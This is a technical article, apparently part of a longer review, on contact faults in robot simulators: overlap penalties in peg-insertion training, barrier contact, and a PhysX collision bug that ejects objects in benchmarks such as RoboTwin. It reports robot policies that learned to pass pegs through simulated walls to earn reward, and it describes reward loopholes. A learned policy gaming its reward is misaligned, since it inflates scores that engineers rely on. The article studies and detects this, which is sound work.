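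The two rules work much better together, for reasons that are not obvious. One possibility is that under the weighting alone, a clumsy attempt with deep overlap earns so little reward that a policy can score better by hovering above the hole than by trying to insert the peg. The filter alone gives full reward for an overlap of 0.9 mm. Together, the filter drops the clumsiest attempts without penalizing them, and the weighting gives more reward for shallower overlaps among the rest.

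### Results on the real robot

The policies ran on a Franka Panda arm without further training or a force sensor. In the insertion test, a person placed each part imprecisely in the gripper, and the program added an error of up to 2 mm to the target position along each horizontal axis.

| Parts | Full insertions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Six pegs | 46 of 60 | 76.7% |
| Gears | 37 of 40 | 92.5% |
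| Two electrical plugs, not used in training | 17 of 20 | 85% |
| All | 100 of 120 | 83.3% |

When the robot also had to find the parts, pick them up and carry them to their sockets, it completed 107 of 120 insertions. In most of the failures, the part slipped in the gripper or became wedged in the hole.

A real peg can't pass through the wall of a socket, so the policies didn't need overlap to succeed at these insertions. Tang and colleagues report no robot trials of policies trained without the penalty, so these insertions don't show how much it contributed.

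The policies at first stopped short of their targets on the real arm, and part of the solution was to remove simulated friction and damping that had no physical basis. Developers often add such terms to keep a simulation stable, but here they made the policies less accurate on hardware.

### Peg insertion in Midas and Bullet

*Midas* provides more direct evidence that a policy can learn to rely on overlap. Its developers used the same learning algorithm to train policies in their own simulator, which forbids overlap, and in Bullet. A gripper had to lower a cylinder 7 cm across into a container 8 cm across, which left 5 mm of room on each side. The policies earned a small reward for moving down and a bonus of 100 to 200 points for reaching the target depth, with more points for getting there sooner and no penalty for overlap.

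After about 20 training iterations, the policy succeeded in over 90 percent of tests in Midas and about 75 percent in Bullet. The developers continued to 30 iterations, ran 200 tests from random starting positions where the parts did not overlap, and recorded where the cylinder ended up in each successful test. A cylinder whose centre is more than 5 mm from the container's axis must overlap the wall. This was the case for 95 percent of the final positions in Bullet and none in Midas. Most of Bullet's successes were therefore physically impossible, so its 75 percent success rate greatly overstates how well its policy could insert a real cylinder.

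The developers also reduced the gap on each side to 1 mm. After 20 iterations, the policy succeeded in 85 percent of tests in Midas, but in only 2 of 100 in Bullet. This second comparison is less informative because the version of Bullet they used has a fixed collision margin of 1 mm, as large as the gap. Bullet had let the cylinder overlap the wall in one task, but in a separate test it couldn't fit a beam 9 mm wide into a 10 mm notch.

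*Midas* includes no trials on a real robot and tests each policy only in the simulator used to train it. Running the Bullet policy in Midas would have shown how many of its insertions still succeed when the walls are solid.

### How a barrier keeps parts apart

Midas uses barrier-based contact, which surrounds every object with a thin repulsive layer. Let s be the gap between two surfaces and ŝ the gap at which the layer starts to act. Li, Ferguson and colleagues (2023), in *Convergent Incremental Potential Contact*, give the barrier energy as

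−κ(s/ŝ − 1)² ln(s/ŝ)

for gaps smaller than ŝ, and zero for larger ones. The constant κ sets the stiffness. The repulsive force grows without limit as the gap closes: it is 1.2κ/ŝ at half the activation distance, 12κ/ŝ at a tenth and 107κ/ŝ at a hundredth.

The barrier alone wouldn't stop a fast object from jumping across the layer in one time step. The program finds the new positions through a series of small adjustments, which reduce the sum of inertia, elastic energy, friction and barrier energy. Before each adjustment, it calculates how far the objects can travel along their paths before they touch, and stops them short of that point. Objects that start apart therefore stay apart, even with a long time step. The method can't repair an overlap in the starting position, so the designer has to remove it first.

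Barriers can absorb a lot of energy. Chen, Li and colleagues, in *A Unified Newton Barrier Method for Multibody Dynamics*, compare the layer to an elastic coating that stores energy as two objects approach and releases it as they separate. As with the spring floor, the integration rule affects how much energy returns. When they dropped a cube from 1 m with a time step of 10 ms, it lost nearly 90 percent of its energy at the first bounce with implicit Euler. With BDF-2, a more accurate rule that also uses the state before last, it lost about 30 percent. Shortening the step to 1 ms reduced the loss with BDF-2 to about 1 percent, while implicit Euler still lost a noticeable amount at 0.1 ms. These losses hardly matter when a robot inserts a peg slowly, but a hopping robot could come to depend on them.

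The other drawback is the amount of computation, since each adjustment requires solving a large system of equations and checking every path for collisions. In *Sharing Structure, Not Decisions*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that most time steps in their benchmarks needed only two adjustments, but one step in a cloth-pressing task needed 371. If thousands of simulations run in lockstep, all of them wait for the slowest. Their system lets each simulation move on as soon as it finishes a step. On one H100 graphics processor, it completes between 6,600 and 36,000 steps a second, depending on the task, so a billion steps would take between 8 and 42 hours.

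This is fast enough for some reinforcement learning. In one test, a policy learned to pick up a cube, reaching sustained success above 90 percent in a median of about half an hour. Luo and colleagues also compared their system with solvers in Newton that use penalty-style contact, on five tasks involving cloth, cables and soft blocks. At default settings, the barrier system was 2.8 to 7.1 times as fast. But Newton was faster in the two pressing tasks if errors of about 15 mm were acceptable. Rigid pegs are much simpler to simulate than cloth, so a barrier may still be slower for them.

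### Penalising overlap or forbidding it

The penalty in *IndustReal* requires little extra computation and works with an existing engine, but the fault remains and the result depends on the threshold. The 1 mm filter allows an overlap four times as deep as the gap beside a centred peg. Even the strictest limit in the evaluation, 0.5 mm, is twice that gap, and by the calculation above it would let a policy that does not search succeed 44 percent of the time. A lower threshold would be safer but would discard more episodes early in training, when the policy is clumsy. Parts with a tighter fit would need a new threshold.

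The penalty also applies only to the plug and the socket, so a gripper can sink into the object it holds without affecting the score. *GRIP* (2025), a dataset of simulated grasps, reports that in Isaac Gym the gripper penetrated the object by 5 mm on average for bottles and by 8.7 mm across the full dataset. GRIP's own barrier simulator produced no penetration.

A barrier applies to every pair of objects, but it also changes the physics for behaviour that never relied on overlap. In their pressing tests, Luo and colleagues let the barrier act at gaps of up to 2 mm. A peg with 0.25 mm of room would be inside the barrier on all sides, and the repulsion would help centre it before it touched anything, again giving the policy guidance that a real hole doesn't provide. The activation distance has to be smaller than the gap to avoid this. Midas can simulate gaps as small as a ten-thousandth of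 a millimetre this way, but a thinner barrier is stiffer and can be harder to compute.

Forbidding overlap doesn't necessarily prevent false energy either. The system built by Luo and colleagues adjusts the barrier stiffness κ as it runs. If κ rises while two objects are inside the barrier, so does the stored energy, much as a sudden change of stiffness added energy in the simulations of cracking solids. Implicit integration may remove more energy than this adds, but the absence of overlap doesn't prove that it does.

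Engineers can also train a policy in a fast engine with an overlap penalty and then test it in a barrier simulator. A few thousand test episodes require far less computation than training. A policy that had learned to pass through walls would fail the test, although a policy could also fail because friction or damping differs between the two simulators.

### What later assembly projects use

Most later projects have kept simulators that allow overlap. *AutoMate* (Tang, Akinola and colleagues, 2024) extended the *IndustReal* approach to 100 pairs of parts. Many of the original computer models overlapped when assembled, so the team first moved their surfaces apart to leave 0.5 mm of room on each side. Penalising overlap was not enough for parts with more complicated shapes. The *IndustReal* method succeeded in an average of 38 percent of simulated trials across the 100 pairs, and adding a reward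 for following reversed disassembly paths raised this to 81.5 percent.

*AutoMate* also applies the overlap penalty at every time step instead of once per episode, so a brief overlap no longer reduces the reward for the whole attempt. But its published formula adds the success bonus after the weighting, so a policy that reaches the goal by passing through the socket would keep the full bonus. The *IndustReal* formula would have reduced it. Policies for individual pairs succeeded in 86.5 percent of 200 trials on a real robot, so they can't have depended heavily on this loophole.

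*Isaac Lab* (2025), NVIDIA's successor to Isaac Gym, includes assembly tasks based on a standard board of parts from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *Fabrica* (2025), which trains two-armed robots to assemble multi-part objects, still uses Isaac Gym. *Play2Perfect* (2026) trains robot hands in the related Isaac Sim at 120 physics steps a second, the same rate as *IndustReal* three years earlier. It runs 12,288 parallel simulations for assembly, half as many as it uses for the free-play training that comes first, because contact between the parts takes more memory.

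*Assembling Two Parts in One Hand* (2026) addresses overlap at the start of an episode. Placing objects at random positions could put them inside the robot's fingers, so the program instead holds the hand still and nudges the objects into new positions with brief forces. This lets the engine resolve any contact before the policy takes over.

Other projects rely more on the real robot. *SPARR* (2026) starts with policies from *AutoMate* and notes that policies trained in simulation typically succeed up to about 80 percent of the time on hardware. It then trains a second policy on the real robot to correct the first one's actions. Overlap can't earn a reward in this second stage, but each trial takes time and wears the parts.

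*InsertAnything* (2026) reaches a higher success rate without any training on hardware, succeeding in 95 percent of trials across eight real tasks its policy had not encountered. The policy learned only a simulated hexagonal insertion, with smoothed force signals to stabilise learning. *AlphaNIST* (2026) reports success rates above 98 percent in Isaac Lab for a single policy trained on 20 assembly tasks. Its reward depends only on whether the task is complete, so if the success test accepts a part that overlaps its socket, the policy receives the same reward for an impossible insertion as for a real one.

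## Robot benchmarks in which the simulator ejects the object

A contact fault can also make a good policy fail. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) audited five robot benchmarks and found episodes in which the robot put an object in the right place and the physics engine then ejected it. The benchmarks counted these episodes as failures.

The clearest example comes from RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark of 50 tasks that runs on PhysX with a time step of 4 ms. The robot lowers a 10 g can into a basket and lets go. In a single step, the can's speed then jumps from 0.2 m/s to 22 m/s, although no part of the robot is touching it. This adds 2.4 J of false energy, enough to throw the can about 25 m into the air. The launch happens between two camera frames, so a video shows the can flying away but not the cause.

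Zhou and colleagues call it a contact artifact when an object starts moving at a contact and moves faster than gravity or the robot's own contact can explain.

### Failures after a correct placement

The audit tested two policies on RoboTwin. LingBot-VA predicts future video along with the robot's actions, and HyVLA chooses actions from camera images and a written instruction. Most artifacts occurred in five tasks that involve thin-walled containers, such as putting bread in a basket or stacking bowls. LingBot-VA failed in 44 of 260 episodes on these tasks, and 40 of those failures contained an artifact. HyVLA failed in 10 of 100 episodes, and 6 of those failures contained an artifact. On the other 45 tasks, 12 of LingBot-VA's 146 failures contained an artifact.

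RoboTwin's own demonstrations fail in the same way. Before it scores a policy on a starting layout, the benchmark runs a scripted robot that has the exact position of every object. In the can task, the script failed on 22 layouts. Sixteen of these failures contained an artifact, and 13 of the 16 succeeded when Zhou and colleagues replayed them with a limit on the push-out velocity. Poor perception can't explain the script's failures, because it has the exact positions. The benchmark skips layouts on which the script fails, so the fault also affects which layouts count towards a policy's score.

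### An overlap that did not exist

The can and the basket were not overlapping when the engine pushed them apart. At the start of the step, the two pieces involved were 21 mm apart, yet PhysX calculated an overlap of 27.5 mm. Zhou and colleagues traced the error through the collision code:

1. PhysX represents the can as 22 convex pieces and the basket as 54, and it looks for contacts between nearby pieces.
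2. For each pair, an algorithm called GJK searches for the two closest points. It works with a small set of trial points, often a triangle, and keeps replacing them to shorten the distance.
3. Very thin or tiny triangles cause rounding errors, so PhysX 5.3.1 discards a triangle if |ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³, where ab and ac are two of its sides in metres.
4. Without the triangle, the search stalls and stops early. It returns points that are not the closest, and it skips the check that would have ruled out a contact at this distance.
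5. From these points, the engine selects a face on the far side of one piece. Measured from that face, the other piece seems to be inside, at a depth equal to the real gap plus the thickness of the piece.
6. The solver removes this whole depth in one step.

The threshold in the third step is much too large for household objects. The length of ab × ac is twice the triangle's area, so the test rejects any triangle smaller than about 1.7 cm², including a right triangle with two 1.8 cm sides. PhysX 5.4.0 lowered the threshold to 2⁻⁴⁶, which rejects a right triangle with two equal sides only if those sides are shorter than about a third of a millimetre. But SAPIEN, the simulator that RoboTwin uses, still contained version 5.3.1.

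Across 99 artifacts in the can task, the median false overlap was 21.5 mm. Removing an overlap of that size in 4 ms requires a speed of 5.4 m/s, close to the median velocity change of 4.4 m/s. The same calculation gives only 6.9 m/s for the can that left at 22 m/s. Repeated solver passes may have added to the push. In a separate test with a real overlap of 20 mm, raising the number of position passes from 10 to 32 increased the exit speed from 4.2 to 11.9 m/s.

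NVIDIA's *Best Practices Guide* warns that bodies that overlap when created may explode because PhysX tries to separate them in a single step. It recommends limiting the push-out velocity. Because the warning covers real overlaps, it would not lead a benchmark designer to suspect a problem with a can that starts well clear of the basket wall.

To confirm the cause, Zhou and colleagues ran PhysX's contact code outside the simulator on recorded positions. The code reproduced all 20 false contacts they had traced. With the smaller threshold, it produced none of them and left the depth of four real overlaps unchanged. Version 5.4.0 made another change to the same routine, but that change did not remove the false contacts they tested.

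### What happened with the smaller threshold

Zhou and colleagues then changed this one constant inside the simulator and ran new episodes.

| | Original threshold | Smaller threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted can task, layouts with an artifact | 18 of 60 | 1 of 60 |
| Scripted task with three bowls, layouts with an artifact | 6 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| LingBot-VA successes, five container tasks | 89 of 100 | 98 of 100 |
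| HyVLA successes, five container tasks | 269 of 300 | 290 of 300 |
| LingBot-VA successes, 39 other tasks | 721 of 780 | 719 of 780 |

With the smaller threshold, the number of episodes with an artifact fell from 12 to 0 for LingBot-VA and from 40 to 1 for HyVLA. The evidence that success rates also rose is stronger for HyVLA, which ran more episodes. Of the 83 layouts LingBot-VA ran with both thresholds, it succeeded on 8 only with the smaller threshold and on 2 only with the original. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in nine.

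The smaller threshold doesn't help when the overlap is real. In another test, a heavy cube landed on a light one in PhysX, the two overlapped by 32 mm, and the light cube shot out at 63 m/s with either threshold. PhysX also produces false contacts when it runs on a graphics processor, where it uses different collision code. Zhou and colleagues have not yet traced the source of those contacts.

### How SIMUGUARD detects an artifact

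The audit used SIMUGUARD, a program that attaches to a benchmark's evaluation script. At every physics step it records the commands to the robot's joints, the position and velocity of every body, and the depth and impulse of every contact. In SAPIEN this adds 7.5 to 11.6 ms of computing to each 4 ms step. The program flags an event if it passes three tests:

- **Sudden motion.** The object has touched another body in the last 40 ms, is moving faster than 0.5 m/s, and has changed velocity by at least 0.35 m/s in one 4 ms step, which is about nine times the acceleration of gravity. Within 240 ms, it must also travel at least 4 cm and either fly free for 16 ms or stay in violent contact with its container.
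- **Gravity.** Its peak speed in the next 0.1 s is more than 1.5 times √(2gΔz), the speed it would have gained by falling through the height Δz that it has just dropped.
- **Indirect pushes.** Its peak speed is at least 1.5 times that of any body through which the robot could have pushed it. This excludes bread in a basket that the robot shoves across the floor.

These tests compare speeds, not energy, so they can miss a substantial gain in energy. Suppose a falling object lands at 3 m/s and rebounds at 4 m/s, like the hopping machine in the first section. Its energy has risen by 78 percent, which an energy balance would detect, but the gravity test discards the event because the object's speed is only 1.33 times the free-fall speed.

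Flags are more reliable on some benchmarks than on others. For the can task, five robotics engineers judged 37 of 40 flagged events physically implausible, and none of 20 clips of fast but unflagged motion. One of the researchers watched 400 episodes from two other benchmarks and found a real artifact in only 26 percent of the flagged episodes on RoboLab and 30 percent on RoboDojo. Many of the false alarms came from objects dropping at the start of an episode or from a shelf rack sliding on a table.

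The same review found one missed fault in 200 unflagged episodes. Most episodes have no flag, so even a low miss rate could mean many missed faults. For one RoboLab policy, π0.5, the upper end of the 95 percent interval is about 10 percent of unflagged episodes. At that rate, the program would have missed roughly 200 faulty episodes and caught 100. On the five RoboTwin container tasks, missed faults could explain at most four of LingBot-VA's failures, because only four had no flag.

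### Four ways to score the affected episodes

Once a benchmark has flagged its artifacts, it still has to decide how to count those episodes. Zhou and colleagues replay each one with the recorded robot commands but limit the push-out velocity of the ejected body to 1 m/s, from 0.1 s before the artifact to 0.2 s after it. The benchmark's usual success check then scores the replay:

corrected success rate = [S + Σ(r − y)] / N

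S is the number of recorded successes in N episodes. For each flagged episode, y is the recorded result and r is the replay result, where 1 means success and 0 means failure.

The replay has to start from the beginning of the episode. According to NVIDIA's *Known Physics Limitations*, PhysX keeps internal contact data that users can't save and restore, so a simulation that resumes while bodies are touching may produce different motion. SIMUGUARD therefore rebuilds the scene and repeats every command. In all 69 replays for the five tasks, the motion matched the recording exactly until the limit took effect.

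With the limit applied, 21 of LingBot-VA's 40 failures with an artifact became successes. Another 19 episodes with an artifact had originally counted as successes, sometimes because the can landed back in the basket, and 10 of those became failures. As a check, Zhou and colleagues applied the same limit to 133 episodes without an artifact, and no result changed.

They compare the replay with three other scores for the same five tasks:

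| Way of scoring | Assumption | LingBot-VA | HyVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | Every ejection is the policy's fault | 83.1% | 90.0% |
| Replay with a brief limit | The recorded actions still suit the situation | 87.3% | 91.0% |
| Leave out flagged episodes | They are as hard as the others | 98.0% | 95.6% |
| New episodes with the limit always on | The limit affects nothing else | 87.1% | 78.4% |

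Keeping the limit on throughout changes the task. With it on, LingBot-VA's success at placing various objects in a basket fell from 90 to 50 percent, perhaps because gripped objects sink further into the fingers when the engine separates them slowly.

Zhou and colleagues prefer the replay because it keeps the policy's actions and changes the physics of only one body for 0.3 s. But leaving out the flagged episodes came closer than the replay did to the results with the smaller threshold (98 percent for LingBot-VA and 97 percent for HyVLA). One likely reason is that the replay slows the false push without removing it, and the recorded actions can't adapt if the object ends up somewhere else.

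Excluding the affected episodes worked well here because the policies were usually not at fault, but it would overstate the success rate of a policy that benefits from artifacts. Suppose a policy succeeds properly in 40 of 100 episodes, succeeds in another 40 only because the engine throws the object into place, and fails in 20. The reported score is 80 percent. Excluding the 40 artifact episodes gives 40 out of 60, or 67 percent, although the policy can do the task only 40 percent of the time.

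A safety test should therefore also report the lowest possible score, which counts every flagged episode as a failure. For LingBot-VA, this score is 75.8 percent, compared with 98.5 percent if every flagged episode counts as a success. Even this range assumes the detector missed nothing that would change the score.

### Did the artifacts change the rankings?

HyVLA scores higher than LingBot-VA on the five container tasks in the reported results, but lower when flagged episodes are excluded. With the smaller threshold, the two are too close to rank.

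Zhou and colleagues also compared how five models ranked in simulation and on a real two-armed robot. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders match perfectly, rose from 0.40 with the original threshold to 0.97 with the smaller one. This result is encouraging but fragile, because each model made only 30 attempts on the real robot and the top four had between 20 and 24 successes. The 0.97 figure also uses only the first 100 of HyVLA's 300 episodes with the smaller threshold. Using all 300 would move HyVLA above another model and lower the correlation to about 0.87.

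Leaving out episodes with an artifact raised the scores on RoboLab, LIBERO and RoboCasa by at most one point. It raised XR-1's score on RoboDojo by 8.5 points, but that test had only 40 episodes. The RoboLab figures in the next table are estimates based on the human review.

| Benchmark and engine | Policy | Episodes with an artifact | Reported success | Success without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
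| RoboTwin, PhysX | LingBot-VA | 80 of 2,060 | 90.8% | 93.0% |
| RoboLab, PhysX | π0.5 | about 100 of 2,400 | 28.1% | 28.5% |
| RoboLab, PhysX | GR00T N1.7 | about 96 of 2,400 | 8.8% | 9.1% |
| RoboDojo, PhysX | XR-1 | 7 of 40 | 40.0% | 48.5% |
| LIBERO, MuJoCo | π0.5 | 2 of 400 | 95.2% | 95.5% |
| RoboCasa, MuJoCo | XR-1 | 5 of 300 | 61.7% | 62.7% |

An artifact lowers a score only if the policy would otherwise have succeeded, so weak policies lose little. A larger RoboDojo test with eight models and 2,880 episodes supports this. The program flagged 14 percent of the episodes, but correcting the scores changed no model's rank, and the correlation with real-world results stayed at 0.81. Artifacts therefore don't explain the gap between simulation and reality on that benchmark.

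MuJoCo's artifacts were rarer and slower, and no object exceeded 1.6 m/s. In one case, as a robot put a mug into a microwave, MuJoCo calculated a false contact 243 mm deep, while its separate distance calculation gave 1.4 mm. The mug flew out of the gripper and the episode failed.

### Buried objects and sticky grippers

In LIBERO, 650 of the 2,000 stored starting states place objects inside the floor or a table, up to 38 mm deep. MuJoCo pushes them out at up to 1.8 m/s, and they hop and come to rest before the policy takes its first action. The effect on the score is negligible. π0.5 succeeded in 96.2 percent of the episodes that began this way and in 94.8 percent of the rest. An engine that removed the whole overlap in one of LIBERO's 2 ms steps would throw the deepest objects out at 19 m/s, and they might not land in the right place for the task.

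In RoboLab, some objects stay attached to a gripper after it opens, and the cause is still unknown. In one episode, a drill hangs from a single finger beyond the edge of the table. The ejection tests can miss this fault because the object may never move suddenly, so Zhou and colleagues wrote a separate rule. It flags an episode if, half a second after the gripper opens, the object touches only the fingers and then moves at least 10 cm with them within two seconds. The rule flagged 179 of 4,800 episodes. The researchers checked 20 of those by eye, and 10 showed an object sticking to the gripper or passing through it. Leaving out all 179 would raise π0.5's score from 28.1 to 29.2 percent.

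SIMUGUARD would also miss the impossible insertions in Bullet that *Midas* measured, as long as the peg slid smoothly into the wall. In those cases, the fault raised the score without ejecting any object.

### False contacts in safety scores

Some safety benchmarks use simulated contact forces directly. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) rescored tasks from LIBERO and RoboCasa, counting an episode as unsafe if, for example, a contact force exceeded 200 N or a bystander object moved more than 5 mm. Fifteen policies succeeded in over 90 percent of LIBERO episodes, but 18 to 28 percent of their episodes were unsafe.

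In LIBERO, the typical force violation lasted only one control step, or 50 ms. When Fan and colleagues required the force to stay above the limit for two steps, 64 percent of LIBERO's force violations disappeared, along with 30 percent of RoboCasa's. Under this rule, 10 to 22 percent of the fifteen policies' episodes were still unsafe. A brief spike may be a false contact or a real knock, and the two can't be told apart by duration alone. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the force values partly reflect the engine, which can also smooth out the peak of a real impact.

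The mug in the microwave shows how a false contact could distort such a score. The contact force was 412 N, more than twice the limit, so an error in collision detection would count as a serious safety violation by the policy. Ejections like this are too rare to explain most of the violations. Zhou and colleagues found artifacts in 0.5 percent of LIBERO episodes, while Fan and colleagues found excessive forces in about 12 percent. But a false force on a firmly held or fixed object may not eject anything, so the number of false violations is unknown.

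Safety testers therefore need to check contacts in successful episodes as well as failed ones. If they check only the failures, they will stop blaming policies for failures the simulator caused but will still count successes it caused. Training in the same engine could produce more of these successes, because a policy could learn to release objects where a false push carries them to the goal. Nothing in the audit suggests that the tested policies did this.

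Testers can detect some false contacts using only the recorded positions and contacts. A real overlap can't deepen faster than the two bodies move, so a contact that becomes 30 mm deep while they move less than a millimetre is false. In RoboDojo, the human reviewer confirmed an artifact in 15 of the 18 flagged episodes with this mismatch, compared with 8 of the 62 flagged episodes in which the contact was shallower than 3 mm. This check misses real overlaps, such as a peg pressed slowly into a wall, so testers also need a depth limit smaller than the clearance between the parts.
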